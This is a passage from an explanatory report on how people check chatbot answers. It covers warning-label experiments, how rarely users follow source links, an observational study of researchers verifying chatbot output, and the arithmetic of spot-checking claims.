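People who chose to click may already have been suspicious, which would explain part of their lower trust. The compulsory button is a fairer test because people had to use it whether or not they were suspicious. It also removes the user's main difficulty, which is having no reason to check. But a button like this works only if the checker behind it is reliable, and a company with a reliable checker could run it before showing anyone the answer.

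Because every answer was false, the experiment could not show whether checking would also make people doubt correct answers. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) tested warnings on 419 people, who saw answers from GPT-3.5, some correct and some with small or large fabrications added. One question asked what colour the sun is when viewed from space. The correct answer was white, the slightly false one a "pale violet hue", and the grossly false one a "brilliant shade of neon green". For half the participants, every answer came with a warning that it might contain inaccurate information.

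| Average rating (1 = completely inaccurate, 5 = completely accurate) | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Small fabrications | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Large fabrications | 2.56 | 2.30 |

The warning made people a little more skeptical of false answers without making them doubt correct ones. It worked better on large fabrications, which people already distrusted. Even with the warning, people rated small fabrications above the midpoint of the scale. The left-hand column is more encouraging because it shows that even without a warning, people rated small fabrications well below correct answers, so many users notice something on general-knowledge questions. However, they were rating the accuracy of 18 answers in a row, which is itself a strong hint to look for errors.

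According to TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* (2026), however, the review by Blanchard and colleagues found that warnings had weak and mixed effects, and found little research on whether citations help. A permanent warning also doesn't help users tell good answers from bad ones, since it appears beside both.

Companies often point to source links as the remedy. When asked about the shopping test, a Google spokesperson acknowledged that Gemini can be wrong but stressed that it provides these links, according to Daily Pakistan's *Online Shopping through ChatGPT could lead Users to Scam Websites, study warns*. Few people seem to use them. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports a 2026 Reuters Institute survey in which 4% of all respondents said they always or often click through from chatbots to the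 original sources, compared with 19% for search engines. Only about a tenth of people use chatbots for news each week, though, so the share may be much higher among those who do.

### How researchers check answers

Academic researchers should be among the best at checking, since they have training, library access and a reputation to lose. In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 16 of them use chatbots for tasks they had already planned. The observers did not mention beforehand that they were interested in checking.

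Most participants were wary, and nine said they did not trust language models. They still checked selectively. When they asked for a summary of a paper they knew, they compared parts of it with what they remembered. They often accepted summaries of unfamiliar papers without checking, although they were least able to spot mistakes in those. Six participants put off checking until they needed the information for their own writing. This saves effort on material they never use, but they may have built other ideas on the information before they check it.

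One successful check could also lead a user to stop checking. A participant who had previously received inaccurate quotations looked up one of several in a conversation, found both halves of it in the source, and did not check the others. If one of four quotations is false, checking one at random will miss it three times out of four.

Some people tried to check a chatbot's answers and failed. One researcher asked three times for sources and received invented references and the same two links. Others searched a paper for the chatbot's wording and found nothing, because the chatbot had paraphrased. Another opened a page that wrongly labelled a study as a systematic review, believed the label, and discarded a paper that might have been useful.

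Six of the 16 participants noticed inaccuracies and accepted them. One saw that a summary named the wrong version of a GPT model and decided it "kind of doesn't matter". She was probably right, for her purpose. With only 16 participants, the study is too small to show how common any of this is.

### When checking costs more than the chatbot saves

A chatbot saves time partly because the user does not read the sources. Suppose it takes one minute to write a briefing that would have taken the user 40 minutes, and the briefing contains 12 factual claims. At Illingworth's two minutes per claim, checking all of them takes 24 minutes, so the user still saves 15 minutes. If each check takes five minutes because the user has to read a few pages to see whether the source supports the claim, checking takes an hour, which is longer than writing the briefing without help.

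Checking a few claims is a sensible compromise, but it works better for judging the whole answer than for catching a single error. If three of the 12 claims are false, a user who checks three at random has a 62% chance of finding at least one false claim, and will then know to check the rest. If only one is false, the chance is 25%. As chatbots improve and errors become more isolated, users who spot-check will catch a smaller share of the bad answers.

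Users can do better than chance by checking the claims that matter most. The researcher who let the wrong model name pass did go back to the paper to check where its data came from, because her work depended on it. This strategy protects against errors in an answer's claims but not against a missing qualification, because then there is no claim to check.

Nor is there a two-minute check for slant or flattery.

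| Method | What it adds | Invented facts and citations | Slant | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | Knowledge | Good, within the experts' subject | Weak on single answers | Weak without the user's full story |
| Paired requests | A second answer | Misses errors that repeat | Good for the contrast tested | Good when only the user's side or opinion changes |
| Large audit or test shopping | Many answers | Gives a failure rate if someone checks the answers | Good with a stated reference point | Gives a rate for prepared questions only |
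| Randomized trial | Later decisions or outcomes | Shows the effect on decisions, seldom which claim was false | Shows shifts in opinion | Shows changed decisions, but lasting effects need long follow-up |
| Log analysis | Real conversations | Weak without the sources | Difficult, because users ask different things | Finds agreement, but often cannot tell whether it was deserved |
| The user's own check | An outside source | Good for figures and quotations, poor for omissions | Poor without repeated questions | Poor without another person's view |
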